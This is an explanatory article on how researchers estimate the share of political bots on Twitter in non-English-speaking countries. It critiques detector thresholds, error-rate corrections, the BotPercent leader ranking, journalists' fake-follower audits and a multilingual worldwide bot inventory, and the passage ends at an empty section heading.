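# Bots in national politics outside the United States: what has been measured in non-English-speaking countries

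## What counts as a bot and how a bot share is calculated

Political bots are social media accounts run by software to make a politician, party or message look more popular than it is. They follow leaders, repost slogans and push hashtags into trending lists. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes one of the earliest known cases, in which a small network of automated accounts smeared a candidate in a 2010 special election in Massachusetts. A year later, a bot campaign flooded the hashtags Russians were using to discuss their presidential election. Reports from Syria, Mexico and other countries followed.

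Researchers have since tried to measure the problem, nearly always on Twitter (renamed X in 2023). They chose Twitter because it let them download posts and profiles in bulk for free until 2023, as Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Facebook's limits on data kept outsiders from counting bots there. The usual result is a bot share, the percentage of some group that the researchers judge to be bots. That percentage depends on how they define a bot, which group they choose and what mistakes their classification program makes.

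### Bots, human-run fake accounts and fake followers

For purposes of measurement, a bot is an account that relies mainly on software to post, repost or follow, whatever its owner's motive. The account Chile's meteorological agency uses to publish its weather reports is a bot, and so is an account that automatically reposts everything a president writes.

A human-run fake account is operated by a person under a false identity, often for pay. The best-known examples were run by the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers. Journalists called its accounts "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" as if the words meant the same thing. Gorwa and Guilbeault also describe clickworkers, who like and share political messages for small sums. They do much the same job as bots, but they behave enough like ordinary users to get past spam filters and bot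 detectors.

Fake followers are accounts that someone creates or sells to raise another account's follower count, and they may never post. Amplification is the wider term for making a person or message look more popular through follows, likes, reposts or repeated posts. Software or hired people can do this. *Social Bots* (2017) points out that Facebook has written about "false amplification" without using the term "social bot". Platforms also act against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding that they do so, whether people or software run them.

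### Why researchers disagree about the word

The word "bot" had several meanings before Twitter existed. In the 1990s it covered programs that index web pages and programs that chat. Security specialists later used it for home computers that criminals had taken over with malware. The old meanings still cause confusion. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that the often-repeated claim that bots produce more than half of web traffic mostly concerns web crawlers, not fake supporters. On social media, security researchers tended to speak of "socialbots" or "sybils", meaning false identities controlled by an adversary, while social scientists preferred the looser "social bot". *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reviewed this literature and found no consensus. *Exploring social bots* (2024) still described computer scientists as stressing technical traits and social scientists as stressing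 social effects.

*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) compares eighteen academic definitions. All of them include automation, but some also require that the account imitate a person, and some that it do harm. Ng and Carley require neither. They define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and dissolves relationships.

The choice of definition affects counts of political bots. A purchased account that follows a president and stays silent is a bot under Ng and Carley's definition if software runs it, but not under a widely cited 2016 definition, by which a social bot "automatically produces content and interacts with humans". A researcher who took the 2016 wording literally would leave a politician's purchased silent followers out of the count.

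Accounts that mix software and human effort, which the literature calls cyborgs, are even harder to classify. Researchers have not agreed on how much automation makes a person's account a cyborg, or how much human attention makes a bot one. It is also unclear whether a newspaper that posts its headlines automatically is a bot. In the 2017 British general election, some real supporters handed over their own profiles for automated campaigning. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is "totally or partially automated", a wider definition than "mainly automated". They object that Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), whose *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* criticises much of the field, labelled automated news-headline accounts as human. If a detector is designed to catch partial automation, a critic using a narrower definition will count some of its correct results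 as errors. Cresci and colleagues' objection is fair, but a bot share found with the wide definition may include many newspapers, shops and enthusiasts who use scheduling software and are not deceiving anyone.

Ordinary users mean something different by "bot". *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of Twitter users who accuse one another of being bots, warns researchers against treating such accusations as evidence of automation. Fröhling, Li and Assenmacher extended the work to nine languages in *Multilingual Bot Accusations*, using replies from 2011 to early 2023 and a statistical model of which words appear in similar contexts. In Japanese, "bot" stayed close to neutral terms such as "account" and "block". In Russian, its neighbours included "idiot" and "stupid". In German, it was close to "automatic" and "programmed" between 2011 and 2016, but to "Ukraine", "Putin" and "propaganda" by 2022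 and 2023. In Polish, according to Gorwa and Guilbeault, "troll" and "bot" are roughly interchangeable. A local press report that a leader has many bots may therefore refer to paid commentators, or simply to opponents.

### Followers, posting accounts and posts

Researchers who agree on the definition of a bot can still publish very different bot shares for the same politician, because they count different things. Some calculate the share of bots among all the accounts that follow a leader, including those that never post. Others calculate it among the accounts that post or repost in a particular debate, and others report the share of posts that come from bots.

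A newspaper could correctly report a "bot share" as the percentage of bots among a politician's followers, the percentage of bots among accounts posting in a debate, or the percentage of posts written by bots. In an invented example, a prime minister has 100,000 followers, of which 30,000 are bots that only follow. A debate about her budget draws 1,000 posting accounts, made up of 900 people who write two posts each and 100 bots that write twenty each. Bots are then 30% of her followers and 10% of the participants, and they write 2,000 of the 3,800 posts, or 53%.

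There is no general way to convert between bot shares of participants, posts and followers. To get from participants to posts, a researcher has to know how often bots and people post. To get from followers to participants, the researcher has to know which followers take part, and many participants may not follow the prime minister. Emilio Ferrara's survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) gives separate figures for accounts and content on Twitter as a whole. Earlier studies estimated that roughly 9% to 21% of accounts engage in some kind of spam, and that roughly 18% to 30% of content is spam. The higher share for content would be expected if such accounts post more than others do.

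A bot share also depends on which accounts are counted. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts were bots, defining "active" as at least 200 posts in total and 90 within three months. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), which covers every post from a single day, counted any account that posted that day as active and found that nearly 20% of 40 million scored as likely bots. The two studies also used different versions of the detector in different years, so the higher figure in the later study does not show that bots became more common. Ng and Carley found that an average of about 20% of accounts discussing seven events were bots, rising to 43% for an American election, and they suggest that analysts should be alert when the figure exceeds 20%. That baseline may be useful for participants scored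 with the same detector, but it does not apply to a president's followers.

### How a detector produces a percentage

Checking a million followers by hand is impractical, so researchers use bot detectors, programs that estimate from public data how likely an account is to be a bot. The most widely used is Botometer, from Indiana University. Varol and colleagues describe an earlier version in detail.

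A bot detector is trained on labelled accounts, which somebody has already sorted into bots and people, so any mistakes in the labels or gaps in the sample carry over to the detector. The Indiana group started with about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from honeypots, decoy accounts that ordinary users have no reason to follow, so any account that follows one is suspect. Because newer bots might be more sophisticated, the group then took 3,000 further accounts, spread evenly across the range of scores, and sorted them by hand with the help of four volunteers. The volunteers saw examples but had no precise rules, and on average two of them agreed about 75% of the time. All 3,000 accounts had English-language profiles.

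Next the program turns each account into a list of numbers, or features. An earlier version of Botometer computed 1,150 of them from up to 200 of the account's recent posts and 100 posts that mentioned it. Some come from the profile, such as the account's age or the number of digits in its name. Some come from the text, such as the mix of verbs and nouns or the emotional tone of the words. Others describe the rhythm of posting and the network of accounts that repost or mention one another. Some newer detectors replace hand-picked text features with language models that process the posts directly, or with models that analyse the connections around an account. A change of language is most likely to affect the text features. Mendoza, Providel and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, built a Spanish-language detector called Botcheck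 and found that the bots among their labelled Spanish accounts reposted less than people did, whereas studies of English-language accounts had found that bots reposted more.

A learning algorithm then searches the labelled examples for combinations of features that separate bots from people. Botometer's earlier version used a random forest, which combines the results of 100 decision trees to give each account a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the account more closely resembles the labelled bots. Scores for people in the Indiana data clustered around 0.1 and those for the simple honeypot bots around 0.9, but scores for the newer bots clustered around 0.6.

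To turn scores into a count, the researcher picks a threshold and calls every account above it a bot. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that sorted their labelled accounts most accurately. Ng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *FATe of Bots*, note that many academic studies use 0.5 and others 0.7, and that the stricter value yields fewer bots. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) used 0.5 because earlier studies had, which makes comparison easier but doesn't show that 0.5 suits Japanese accounts. On Botometer's alternative scale from 1 to 5, *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) lists earlier thresholds from 2.5 to 4. It repeats its own analysis across the whole range in steps of 0.1 to show how much the results depend on the threshold.

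Finally, the researcher divides the number of flagged accounts by the size of the group, and must also decide how to count accounts the detector can't score. In the same health study, the detector could score only 66.9% of 96,836 accounts. Most of the others no longer existed or were suspended, and some were private. If a detector flags 10% of the accounts it can score in such a group, the share of the whole group is 6.7% when the researcher treats all the missing accounts as people. The share is much higher if many of them were bots that the platform had already caught.

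### The objection that the threshold decides the answer

Gallwitz and Kreil call this whole procedure circular. Suppose that x stands for everything the detector has on an account. The sensible rule is to call the account a bot when

p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human).

The rule flags an account as a bot when p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) is greater than p(Human) × p(x | Human), where p(Bot) is the share of bots in the population and p(x | Bot) is the probability that a bot would show the data x. Suppose an account's behaviour is ten times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, the left side is ten times the right, and the account is flagged. If only 5% are bots, the left side is proportional to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the right side to 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the same account is classified as human. Moving the threshold is therefore equivalent to changing the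 assumed share of bots, which is the number the study set out to find. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that there is little hope of measuring how common bots are with Botometer or similar tools.

One remedy is to calibrate the scores, because a raw score of 0.2 need not mean a 20% chance that an account is a bot. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a set-aside group of labelled accounts to rescale the scores, so that about one in five accounts scored 20% is a bot. The system combines several detectors in a weighted vote, classifies each account as bot or human, and reports the percentage of bots. On ten test communities where exactly half the accounts were bots, its estimates were closer to 50% than those of its rivals. Detectors that relied on profiles or text mostly underestimated the share, and those that relied on networks mostly overestimated it. Tan and colleagues also tested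 communities with 10% to 90% bots, but the share in a political audience may well be only a few per cent, which is below that range. Scores calibrated on one mix of accounts may also be poorly calibrated for another.

The other reply is to measure the detector's mistakes and correct for them. This answers the objection more directly. Once a researcher has fixed a threshold, a hand-checked sample can show how often the detector misclassifies bots and how often it misclassifies people, without the researcher knowing in advance how many bots there are.

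### How errors distort the share, and how to correct it

Sensitivity is the proportion of real bots that a detector flags, and specificity is the proportion of real people that it leaves unflagged. When bots are rare, specificity matters far more, because there are many more people than bots to misclassify.

If 500 of 10,000 accounts (5%) are bots, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 400 of them. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 9,500 people, which is 950. The reported share is then 1,350 accounts, or 13.5%, nearly three times the true share, and about seven in ten of the flagged accounts are people. With a specificity of 97%, the detector wrongly flags only 285 people, for a total of 685 accounts and a reported share of 6.85%.

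Now suppose that these are two countries. Both have 5% bots, but the detector is a little worse at recognising ordinary users in one of them, perhaps because its makers trained it on another language. One country appears to have twice the bot problem of the other. The distortion is worst at low true shares, as the same arithmetic shows for other values:

| True bot share | Reported share if specificity is 90% | Reported share if specificity is 97% |
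|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 6.85% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 18.4% |

The middle column would show 10% for a country with no bots. When the true share is 20%, the two detectors' results differ by less than a third. The detector with the higher specificity then reports too few bots, because the bots it misses outnumber the people it wrongly flags.

The calculation also runs backwards. The reported share is the sum of the bots that the detector catches and the people it wrongly flags:

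reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the less specific detector, the corrected bot share is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%. For the more specific one, it is 0.0385 / 0.77, also 5%, so the difference between the countries disappears.

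The corrected share is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. A researcher who believed that the less specific detector had a specificity of 95%, when it really had 90%, would correct 13.5% to about 11%, still more than double the true share. An error in the other direction can produce a negative estimate, as when a reported share of 6.85% is combined with a specificity of 90%. A negative estimate means that the error rates were probably measured on a different kind of account, for instance those of English-speaking users when the study concerns Indonesians or Chileans.

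Checking a local sample by hand can give better estimates of a tool's error rates. Mendoza and colleagues had annotators examine followers of two Chilean presidential candidates, and the annotators classified 71 as bots and 804 as people. Botcheck classified 67 of the bots and 784 of the people correctly, a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 97.5%. It flagged 87 of the 875 accounts, or 9.9%. Correcting this with the formula gives 8.1%, the share the annotators found. This match is not an independent test of the correction, because the error rates come from the same 875 accounts. The rates are useful for correcting bot counts among the candidates' other followers, whom nobody has checked, though the corrected counts still depend on the annotators' idea of a bot.

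## Bot estimates for followers of presidents and prime ministers

The broadest comparison of political audiences across countries comes from BotPercent, a system Tan and colleagues built to estimate the share of bots in a group. They sampled the Twitter followers of each country's president or prime minister as a stand-in for that country's politically engaged public. The United States had the highest estimated share of bots. Other English-speaking countries were generally above average, and Argentina, France and Nigeria had the lowest shares.

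By then, magazines and news sites had been publishing audits of leaders' followers for ten years. In a 2013 audit, the prime ministers of Malaysia, Thailand and India had larger shares of fake followers than the American president, and Australia's prime minister had a smaller share. The earlier and later results could differ because the shares changed over the decade, but the tools also measured different things.

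### How BotPercent turns followers into a percentage

Tan and colleagues began by merging nine public datasets, containing 1,216,758 accounts in all, because a detector trained on one dataset tends to recognise only the kinds of bots in it. Among the smaller datasets, two draw largely on Italian accounts, one comes from the 2018 American midterm elections, one from posts about company shares, and one from complaints by Botometer users about wrong scores.

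Most of the labelled accounts come from one dataset, *TwiBot-22* (2022). Feng, Tan and colleagues built it by starting from the account of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and tracing follower and following links until they had a million users. They deliberately varied the accounts by age, follower count, number of posts and similar traits, but not by country or language. The nine datasets add up to 1,316,758 users, and subtracting the 100,000 that Tan and colleagues kept for testing gives exactly the total they report. Roughly 218,000 of the rest are unlabelled accounts from an older dataset, TwiBot-20. That leaves about a million labelled accounts, 900,000 of them from TwiBot-22.

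Software labelled most of those 900,000 accounts. Seventeen researchers classified 1,000 accounts by hand, with five people looking at each. Feng and colleagues then trained seven models on 800 of them, added eight hand-written rules (about spam words and verified badges, for instance), and combined the results into a label for every account. The labels matched the researchers' judgement for 90.5% of the accounts set aside as a check. That is not much better than calling every account human, which would be right 86% of the time in a sample with the same share of bot labels as the full million accounts (14%).

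BotPercent applies eight models to each account. Two of them, a random forest and a similar method called AdaBoost, use the account's profile. Two language models, RoBERTa and T5, convert posts and profile descriptions into numbers, which a final layer uses to classify the account as bot or human. The other four learn from the network of who follows whom.

The network models are slow to use on a real audience because scoring one follower requires data on that account's contacts and the contacts' contacts, and Twitter limited how fast researchers could download such data. Tan and colleagues therefore trained simpler models to reproduce the network models' results from each account's own data, a technique called distillation. BotPercent uses these simpler models to estimate the bot share of a president's followers without examining their connections directly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge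 that this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

The next step is temperature scaling, the method they use for calibration. Each model produces two raw numbers for an account, b for bot and h for human, and converts them into a score:

score = exp(b/T) / (exp(b/T) + exp(h/T)).

T is the temperature, a number that Tan and colleagues tuned for each model on their set-aside accounts. If b is larger than h by 2, the score is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature therefore moves an overconfident model's scores closer to 50%. The system then multiplies each model's result by a learned weight and adds up the products. The two profile models have a combined weight of 1.13, the four network models 0.85 and the two text models 0.82.

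Finally, the system counts an account as a bot if its total for "bot" is higher than its total for "human". This step loses some of the benefit of calibration. Changing the temperature never moves a single model's score from one side of 50% to the other, so it changes only how much each model contributes to the total. If a thousand followers each had a 20% chance of being a bot, about 200 of them would be bots, but BotPercent would count them all as people. Adding up the calibrated probabilities would avoid this error if the calibration held for that audience. Because the system still uses a threshold, Gallwitz and Kreil's objection to thresholds still applies.

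### How well it did on accounts with known labels

Tan and colleagues tested BotPercent on ten communities of 10,000 accounts each, taken from TwiBot-22. Five are accounts closely connected to Barack Obama, Elon Musk, CNN, NeurIPS and Lady Gaga. For the other five, Feng and colleagues grouped users who posted similar hashtags. The hashtags they list as examples are almost all English for four of these groups and mainly Spanish for the fifth, where they concern business, entrepreneurship and cycling. None of the ten communities is the audience of a leader outside the United States.

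The estimates for these communities were off by 3.9 percentage points. When Tan and colleagues left out the calibration, which the final count uses only in part, the error rose to 23.8 points. An error of 3.9 points is small for a community where half the accounts are bots, but large for an ordinary audience. Tan and colleagues also ran BotPercent on 105,614 accounts that posted during one week in December 2022 and found that 8.46% were bots. An error of 3.9 points would be almost half of that figure. Their 95% confidence interval, from 8.28% to 8.64%, accounts for sampling error but not for the detector's mistakes.

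A weakness of this test is that the labels of the ten communities come from the same automatic procedure that labelled the rest of TwiBot-22. That procedure used a random forest, AdaBoost and a network model of the same type as one of BotPercent's. Some of BotPercent's agreement with the labels may therefore be due to the similarity between the models.

Tan and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 150 bots and 150 people, drawn from the 1,000 accounts that researchers had judged to be bots or people. BotPercent classified 73.1% of them correctly, slightly fewer than Botometer's 75.5%. But BotPercent had the higher F1 score, 0.726 against 0.585. The F1 score combines the share of bots that a detector finds with the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. Tan and colleagues say Botometer scored lower because it classified too many accounts as human.

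BotPercent's error rates can be calculated from its two results because half of the 300 accounts were bots. If the F1 score refers to bots, as it usually does, the sensitivity was about 71% and the specificity about 75%. A detector with a specificity of 75% wrongly flags a quarter of real people, so it could not have produced a figure of 8.46% for active accounts. As long as BotPercent flags bots more readily than people, its specificity in that group must have been above 91%. Putting the smaller test's sensitivity and specificity into the correction formula from the previous section, with 8.46% as the reported share, gives a bot share of minus 36%.

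BotPercent's error rates therefore vary a great deal from one group of Twitter users to another. This makes countries hard to compare, because nobody has published its error rates for the followers of the French or the Argentine president. As in the previous section's two-country example, a difference of a few percentage points in specificity could change which country appears to have the higher share of bots.

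Independent researchers have also tested the first step, merging datasets. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on all but one of ten datasets, eight of which are in BotPercent's collection, and tested them on the one left out. The average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for random guessing, was between 52% and 57% for six of the ten, including 53% for a set of accounts that had reposted Italian tweets. The detectors did well on three datasets, which Hays and colleagues attribute to accounts shared between datasets or to similar collection methods.

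Hays and colleagues also showed why such datasets can mislead. In one of the most popular, a single yes-or-no question about the word "earthquake" separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from a project on how people report natural disasters. Their test across datasets used only four simple counts, such as followers and posts, and they did not include TwiBot-22. BotPercent uses far more information and may generalise better. Still, the Hays study is a reason to doubt that combining many datasets makes a detector reliable for an audience that none of them covers.

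### What the country ranking leaves out

Tan and colleagues present the country results on a world map, and in their discussion they name the countries at the top and bottom without giving percentages. They do not name the leaders' accounts or report how many followers they sampled for each country, the sampling dates, or the margins of error. Elsewhere in the paper they give more detail, such as the dates and number of celebrities for the comments on celebrities' posts, and the sample of 1,000 users per quarter for American political issues. Varol (2023) argues in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem* that crucial questions need answers before anyone can estimate and compare bot shares properly. Several basic questions about this ranking remain unanswered.

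Sample size matters because bot shares may differ by only a few points between countries. If the true share in a country is 8%, a sample of 1,000 followers would usually give an estimate between roughly 6.3% and 9.7%. Countries in the middle of the ranking could easily swap places by chance.

Estimates can also depend on which account is measured, because many leaders have both a personal account and an official one, and the two can have quite different followers. The American president has followers all over the world, so the American figure may describe an international audience while the figure for a smaller country describes a mostly domestic one.

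Twitter's data service listed the most recent followers first, so a researcher who downloaded the first few thousand would get mostly recent followers. Tan and colleagues do not explain whether they avoided this. They warn that BotPercent is more likely to classify people as bots when they are new to Twitter, so the choice of sample could affect the result. A leader who has just won an election, or whose country has many new users, could appear to have more bots for that reason alone.

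### Does a low bot share mean more genuine debate?

Even if every figure is correct, Tan and colleagues' data cannot support their interpretation of the low figures for Argentina, France and Nigeria as a sign of "more genuine and authentic political discourse".

The sample consists of followers, so its bot share does not show what share of the accounts in a debate are bots. An operation can attack a president with hashtags without following the president's account, and one that promotes an opposition candidate will mostly follow and repost that candidate. France could have few bots among its president's followers and many in its election debates, or the reverse. Ng and Carley, who counted accounts that posted about the Covid-19 pandemic, found roughly equal bot shares across countries.

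Even a good count of bots in a debate would miss people who work under false names. If a government paid commentators to praise it, the bot share would be low but the debate would not be genuine. A high bot share among a leader's followers does not show that the leader bought them, since spam accounts may follow well-known people to look like ordinary users. A low figure could show at most that few of the leader's followers resemble the bots in BotPercent's training data.

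### Which parts of the detector depend on English

Language could affect the ranking through all eight models, though not to the same degree.

| Models | Combined weight | Where language comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest and AdaBoost (profile) | 1.13 | An English sentiment tool, and features based on the letters in names |
| RoBERTa and T5 (text) | 0.82 | Posts and profile descriptions |
| Four network models | 0.85 | Posts and descriptions, converted into numbers by RoBERTa |

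BotPercent rates the sentiment of profile descriptions with VADER, which looks up words in an English list to decide whether a text is positive or negative. Few words in a Spanish or Hindi description are on that list, so VADER will usually rate it as neutral. Sentiment is one of many features, and probably a minor one. RoBERTa and T5 matter more. Tan and colleagues cite the original versions of both, which were trained almost entirely on English text, although multilingual successors existed by 2023. The network models also depend on RoBERTa, since the versions that Feng and colleagues tested start from its numbers for each user's posts and description.

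The profile features also vary with language. BotPercent sorts the characters in account names into 105 groups from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, so a name in Arabic or Japanese letters produces different values from one in Latin letters. Another feature counts how many characters must be changed to turn a user's display name into the account's handle. Twitter allows only Latin letters, digits and underscores in handles, so a display name written in Japanese will differ greatly from the handle even if the account is genuine. Whether this makes the account look more like a bot depends on which accounts in the training data had such names.

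It is hard to tell whether these features raise or lower the bot estimates. The models may lean towards "human" when they get little information from the text, since about 90% of the labelled TwiBot-22 accounts that remained for training were human. Countries where people post in other languages would then appear to have fewer bots, which fits the low figures for France and Argentina. But the models could also mistake unfamiliar text for spam, which would raise the estimates.

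Language bias alone probably did not produce the ranking, though one country is not enough evidence to be sure. Nigeria's bot estimate is also among the lowest, even though the text models should work better there than in France. English is Nigeria's official language, and much of its political discussion on Twitter is in English, often mixed with Nigerian Pidgin and other languages. Nigeria is an exception to Tan and colleagues' finding that English-speaking countries have more bots, unless "English-speaking" covers only countries where most people speak English as their first language.

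Verification could distort the comparison in the same way. Tan and colleagues changed the verified status of every account in a test where half the accounts were bots. BotPercent estimated that 47.7% were bots when all the accounts were verified and 59.9% when none were. Some other detectors did far worse, and one detector's estimate rose from almost 0% to 84%. If Twitter verified accounts more freely in some countries than in others, accounts from the countries where it was stricter would look slightly more like bots.

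Researchers could test fairly cheaply how much language matters by translating the same accounts' posts and descriptions into English, running BotPercent on both versions and comparing the results. Better still, speakers of French, Spanish and other languages could check a few hundred followers from each country by hand. No later study appears to have done either for this ranking, or to have repeated the comparison with another detector. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, which has made a repeat much more expensive.

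### Earlier audits of leaders' followers

Journalists made the earlier comparisons using free websites that checked a leader's followers for signs of being fake. In 2013 *Meld*, a Melbourne magazine for international students, used one called Fake Follower Check on eight leaders, according to the Malaysian site Hype.my. Most of the later figures came from another site, Twitter Audit.

| Leader | Year | Share of followers the tool called fake |
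|---|---|---|
| Najib Razak, Malaysia | 2013 | 70% |
| Yingluck Shinawatra, Thailand | 2013 | 55% |
| Manmohan Singh, India | 2013 | 54% |
| Barack Obama, United States | 2013 | 45% |
| Julia Gillard, Australia | 2013 | 36% |
| Donald Trump, United States | 2017 | about 50% |
| Narendra Modi, India | 2018 | 60% |
| Pope Francis | 2018 | 59% |
| Donald Trump, United States | 2018 | 37% |
| Barack Obama, United States (former president) | 2018 | 13% |

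The 2013 results depend heavily on what the tool counted as fake. According to malaysiastylo (2013), a blog that reposted the findings, these were accounts that followed many others but had few followers or posts. Purchased followers fit that definition, but so do people who joined Twitter to read the news and follow footballers and never posted. A leader in a country where many people had recently joined would probably have a lot of followers like that. The blog listed another 15% of Najib's followers as inactive and only 15% as genuine. It is hard to believe that 85% of a sitting prime minister's followers were fake or inactive, unless the definition included many people who used Twitter only to read.

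The 2018 figures became much better known. After a New York Times investigation of the trade in fake followers, GZERO Media compared five of the world's most followed leaders in *The Graphic Truth* and congratulated King Salman of Saudi Arabia on having the most real followers. Dunya News' *Indian PM Modi ranks top in personalities with highest number of fake* lists the five: Modi, Trump, the Pope, King Salman and President Enrique Peña Nieto of Mexico. Twiplomacy, a project that tracks governments' use of Twitter, shared the graphic on 21 February. It spread among Indian users three weeks later, as Newslaundry's *Of the users following Modi on Twitter, 60% are fake* (2018) describes, and headlines focused on the estimate that 60% of Modi's followers were fake.

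These figures are too unstable to rank leaders by. Protothema's *Half of Donald Trump's twitter followers fake* (2017) reported that Twitter Audit had rated half of Trump's followers fake in June 2017. By the following February, the same tool gave 37%. Some of the drop may be real, since Trump could have gained many genuine followers or Twitter could have deleted bots. The difference between two figures for the Pope is harder to explain. The Week's *Modi has more fake followers than Donald Trump on Twitter* (2018) says 59% of his followers were fake, but also gives Twitter Audit's count of 8,756,945 real and 8,051,011 fake followers, which works out to 48% fake. The two figures may come from audits on different days, but the 11-point difference is about half the gap between Modi's and Trump's fake shares.

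National Herald's *PM Modi is global leader in fake Twitter followers, say reports* explains that the "fake" total also included inactive followers. An Indian voter who opened an account for the 2014 election and then lost interest could count towards Modi's 60%. SBS's *World leaders with most fake followers on Twitter revealed* reported that the same tool found 3.7 million fake followers for Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the rival Congress party, and judged more than half the followers of Arvind Kejriwal, who founded the Aam Aadmi Party, to be bots. These figures could mean that buying followers was common in Indian politics or that India had many users who rarely posted, and the audits cannot distinguish between the two.

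In July 2018, Twitter removed large numbers of suspicious accounts from follower counts, which provided a rough check on these estimates. *Quantifying the impact of the Twitter fake accounts purge* found that Obama lost 2.2 million followers, about 2% of his total, and that the accounts it studied lost an average of 2.8%. Twitter Audit had classified 13% of Obama's followers as fake. The difference could mean that Twitter caught only about one fake follower in six, or that most of the accounts Twitter Audit classified as fake belonged to people who had stopped using Twitter.

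## Bot estimates for online discussions compared across countries

A few research teams have estimated the share of bots among participants in online discussions instead of among followers. Each team ran one detector on accounts from several countries that posted about the same subject or about similar elections. The largest of these studies, Ng and Carley's *Social Cyber Geographical Worldwide Inventory of Bots* (2025), contradicts BotPercent's ranking. It analysed about 100 million posts on Covid-19 vaccines by 31.8 million accounts and found that bots made up about 20% of the accounts in most countries.

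### How the worldwide inventory works

Ng and Carley used a list of vaccine hashtags to collect posts from the first five days of each month of 2021. Only 47.4% of the posts were in English, and most bot detectors work on English text, so they built a new detector called Multilingual BotBuster. Labelled accounts in other languages are scarce (*Social Media Bot Detection Research*, 2025), so they took three existing sets of accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans and used Google Translate to translate the posts into Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They chose these languages because earlier research had described influence campaigns run from countries where they are spoken.

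The detector builds on multilingual BERT, a language model that Google trained on Wikipedia articles in about a hundred languages. Ng and Carley classified accounts that scored above 0.5 as bots.

Ng and Carley assigned accounts to countries using users' profile descriptions. A program picked out words that looked like place names and compared them with a list of countries and of towns with more than 1,000 inhabitants, accepting near matches in spelling. It found a place for 62% of the users who had a description. The country is therefore the one an account claims, as they acknowledge. Many accounts that claimed to be in China early in the pandemic were probably American, and some accounts claimed to be in Antarctica.

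Bot shares differed much more between languages than between countries:

| Language of the posts | Accounts flagged as bots | In the detector's training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 59.5% | No |
| Latvian | 37.5% | No |
| Greek | 28.9% | No |
| Japanese | 28.3% | No |
| Tamil | 22.6% | No |
| Portuguese | 18.7% | No |
| English | 14.7% | Yes |

Ng and Carley also tested whether richer or more populous countries had larger shares of bots. They found an R² of 0.021 for gross domestic product (GDP) and 0.022 for population, so each accounts for only about 2% of the variation. They conclude that people in all countries are equally likely to create bots. But they point out that whoever pays for a bot may not live in the country on its profile, so the data cannot show who creates the bots. If nearly every country has about 20% bots, there is also little variation for GDP to explain. The source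 they cite for GDP is the World Bank's GDP deflator, which is a price index. If they used that series, they tested inflation instead of the size of the economy.

### How accurate the detector is

Ng and Carley report an average accuracy of 82.8% across English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Their results table lists twelve F1 scores for the chosen model, one for each combination of dataset and language, which average 82.79. The reported "accuracy" is therefore almost certainly an average F1 score, which isn't enough on its own to calculate the detector's specificity.

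The detector was tested on accounts from the same three datasets used to train it, with a fifth held back from training each time. Hays and colleagues found that detectors that do well in this kind of test often fail on accounts from other datasets. The Chinese, Russian and Arabic tests also used translations of the same posts, so they show how well the detector handles Google Translate's output, not posts people wrote in those languages. One of the three datasets was not originally in English, since its makers drew it from accounts that had reposted Italian tweets.

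The English result implies that the detector's specificity for English accounts is at least 85.3%, because a detector that flags bots more readily than people can't flag a smaller share of accounts than its false alarm rate. Where the reported share is 20%, the specificity could be anywhere from 80% up, and at 80% there would be no bots, because false alarms would account for the whole share. A similar false alarm rate everywhere could therefore produce a uniform 20% worldwide. Ng and Carley checked a random 1% of the detector's labels by eye, about 318,000 accounts if they sampled all users, but they don't report how many labels were wrong.

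### Thai bots but none in Thailand

Thai has the highest bot share of any language, yet Ng and Carley found no bots in Thailand. They also found none in Mexico, Norway, Sweden and several other places. They suggest that few people use X in some of these places, and mention an average of 0.6 million users, but they give figures of 14.2 million users for Thailand and 12.2 million for Mexico.

The missing Thai accounts turn up elsewhere in their results. Thai is the third most common language among the bots they placed in Russia and in China, and the second among those they placed in Antarctica. Ng and Carley interpret a mismatch of this kind as a sign that bots address speakers of a language abroad. A more likely explanation is that the program could not handle profiles in Thai letters and matched whatever else it found to the wrong place. Other results fit this explanation:

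- Two of the five leading hashtags among the bots placed in Russia are #AWANIpagi and #NormaBaharu. They are Malay, and Awani is a Malaysian news channel.
- The bots placed in Niger, where the official language was French, wrote mostly in English, so some of them may have been Nigerian.
- Ng and Carley list North Africa as having no bots, but they also report which languages the bots in Algeria used.

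The 59.5% figure for Thai probably also has a technical cause. Ng and Carley used the original, "uncased" version of multilingual BERT. Google had left Thai out of that version because the method it used to split text into pieces could not handle long strings of letters without spaces. The detector would have had little usable input except links, numbers and English hashtags. In two of the three training sets, about half of the accounts are bots, so a detector with almost no information could easily flag half of all accounts.

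### What the 20% is a percentage of

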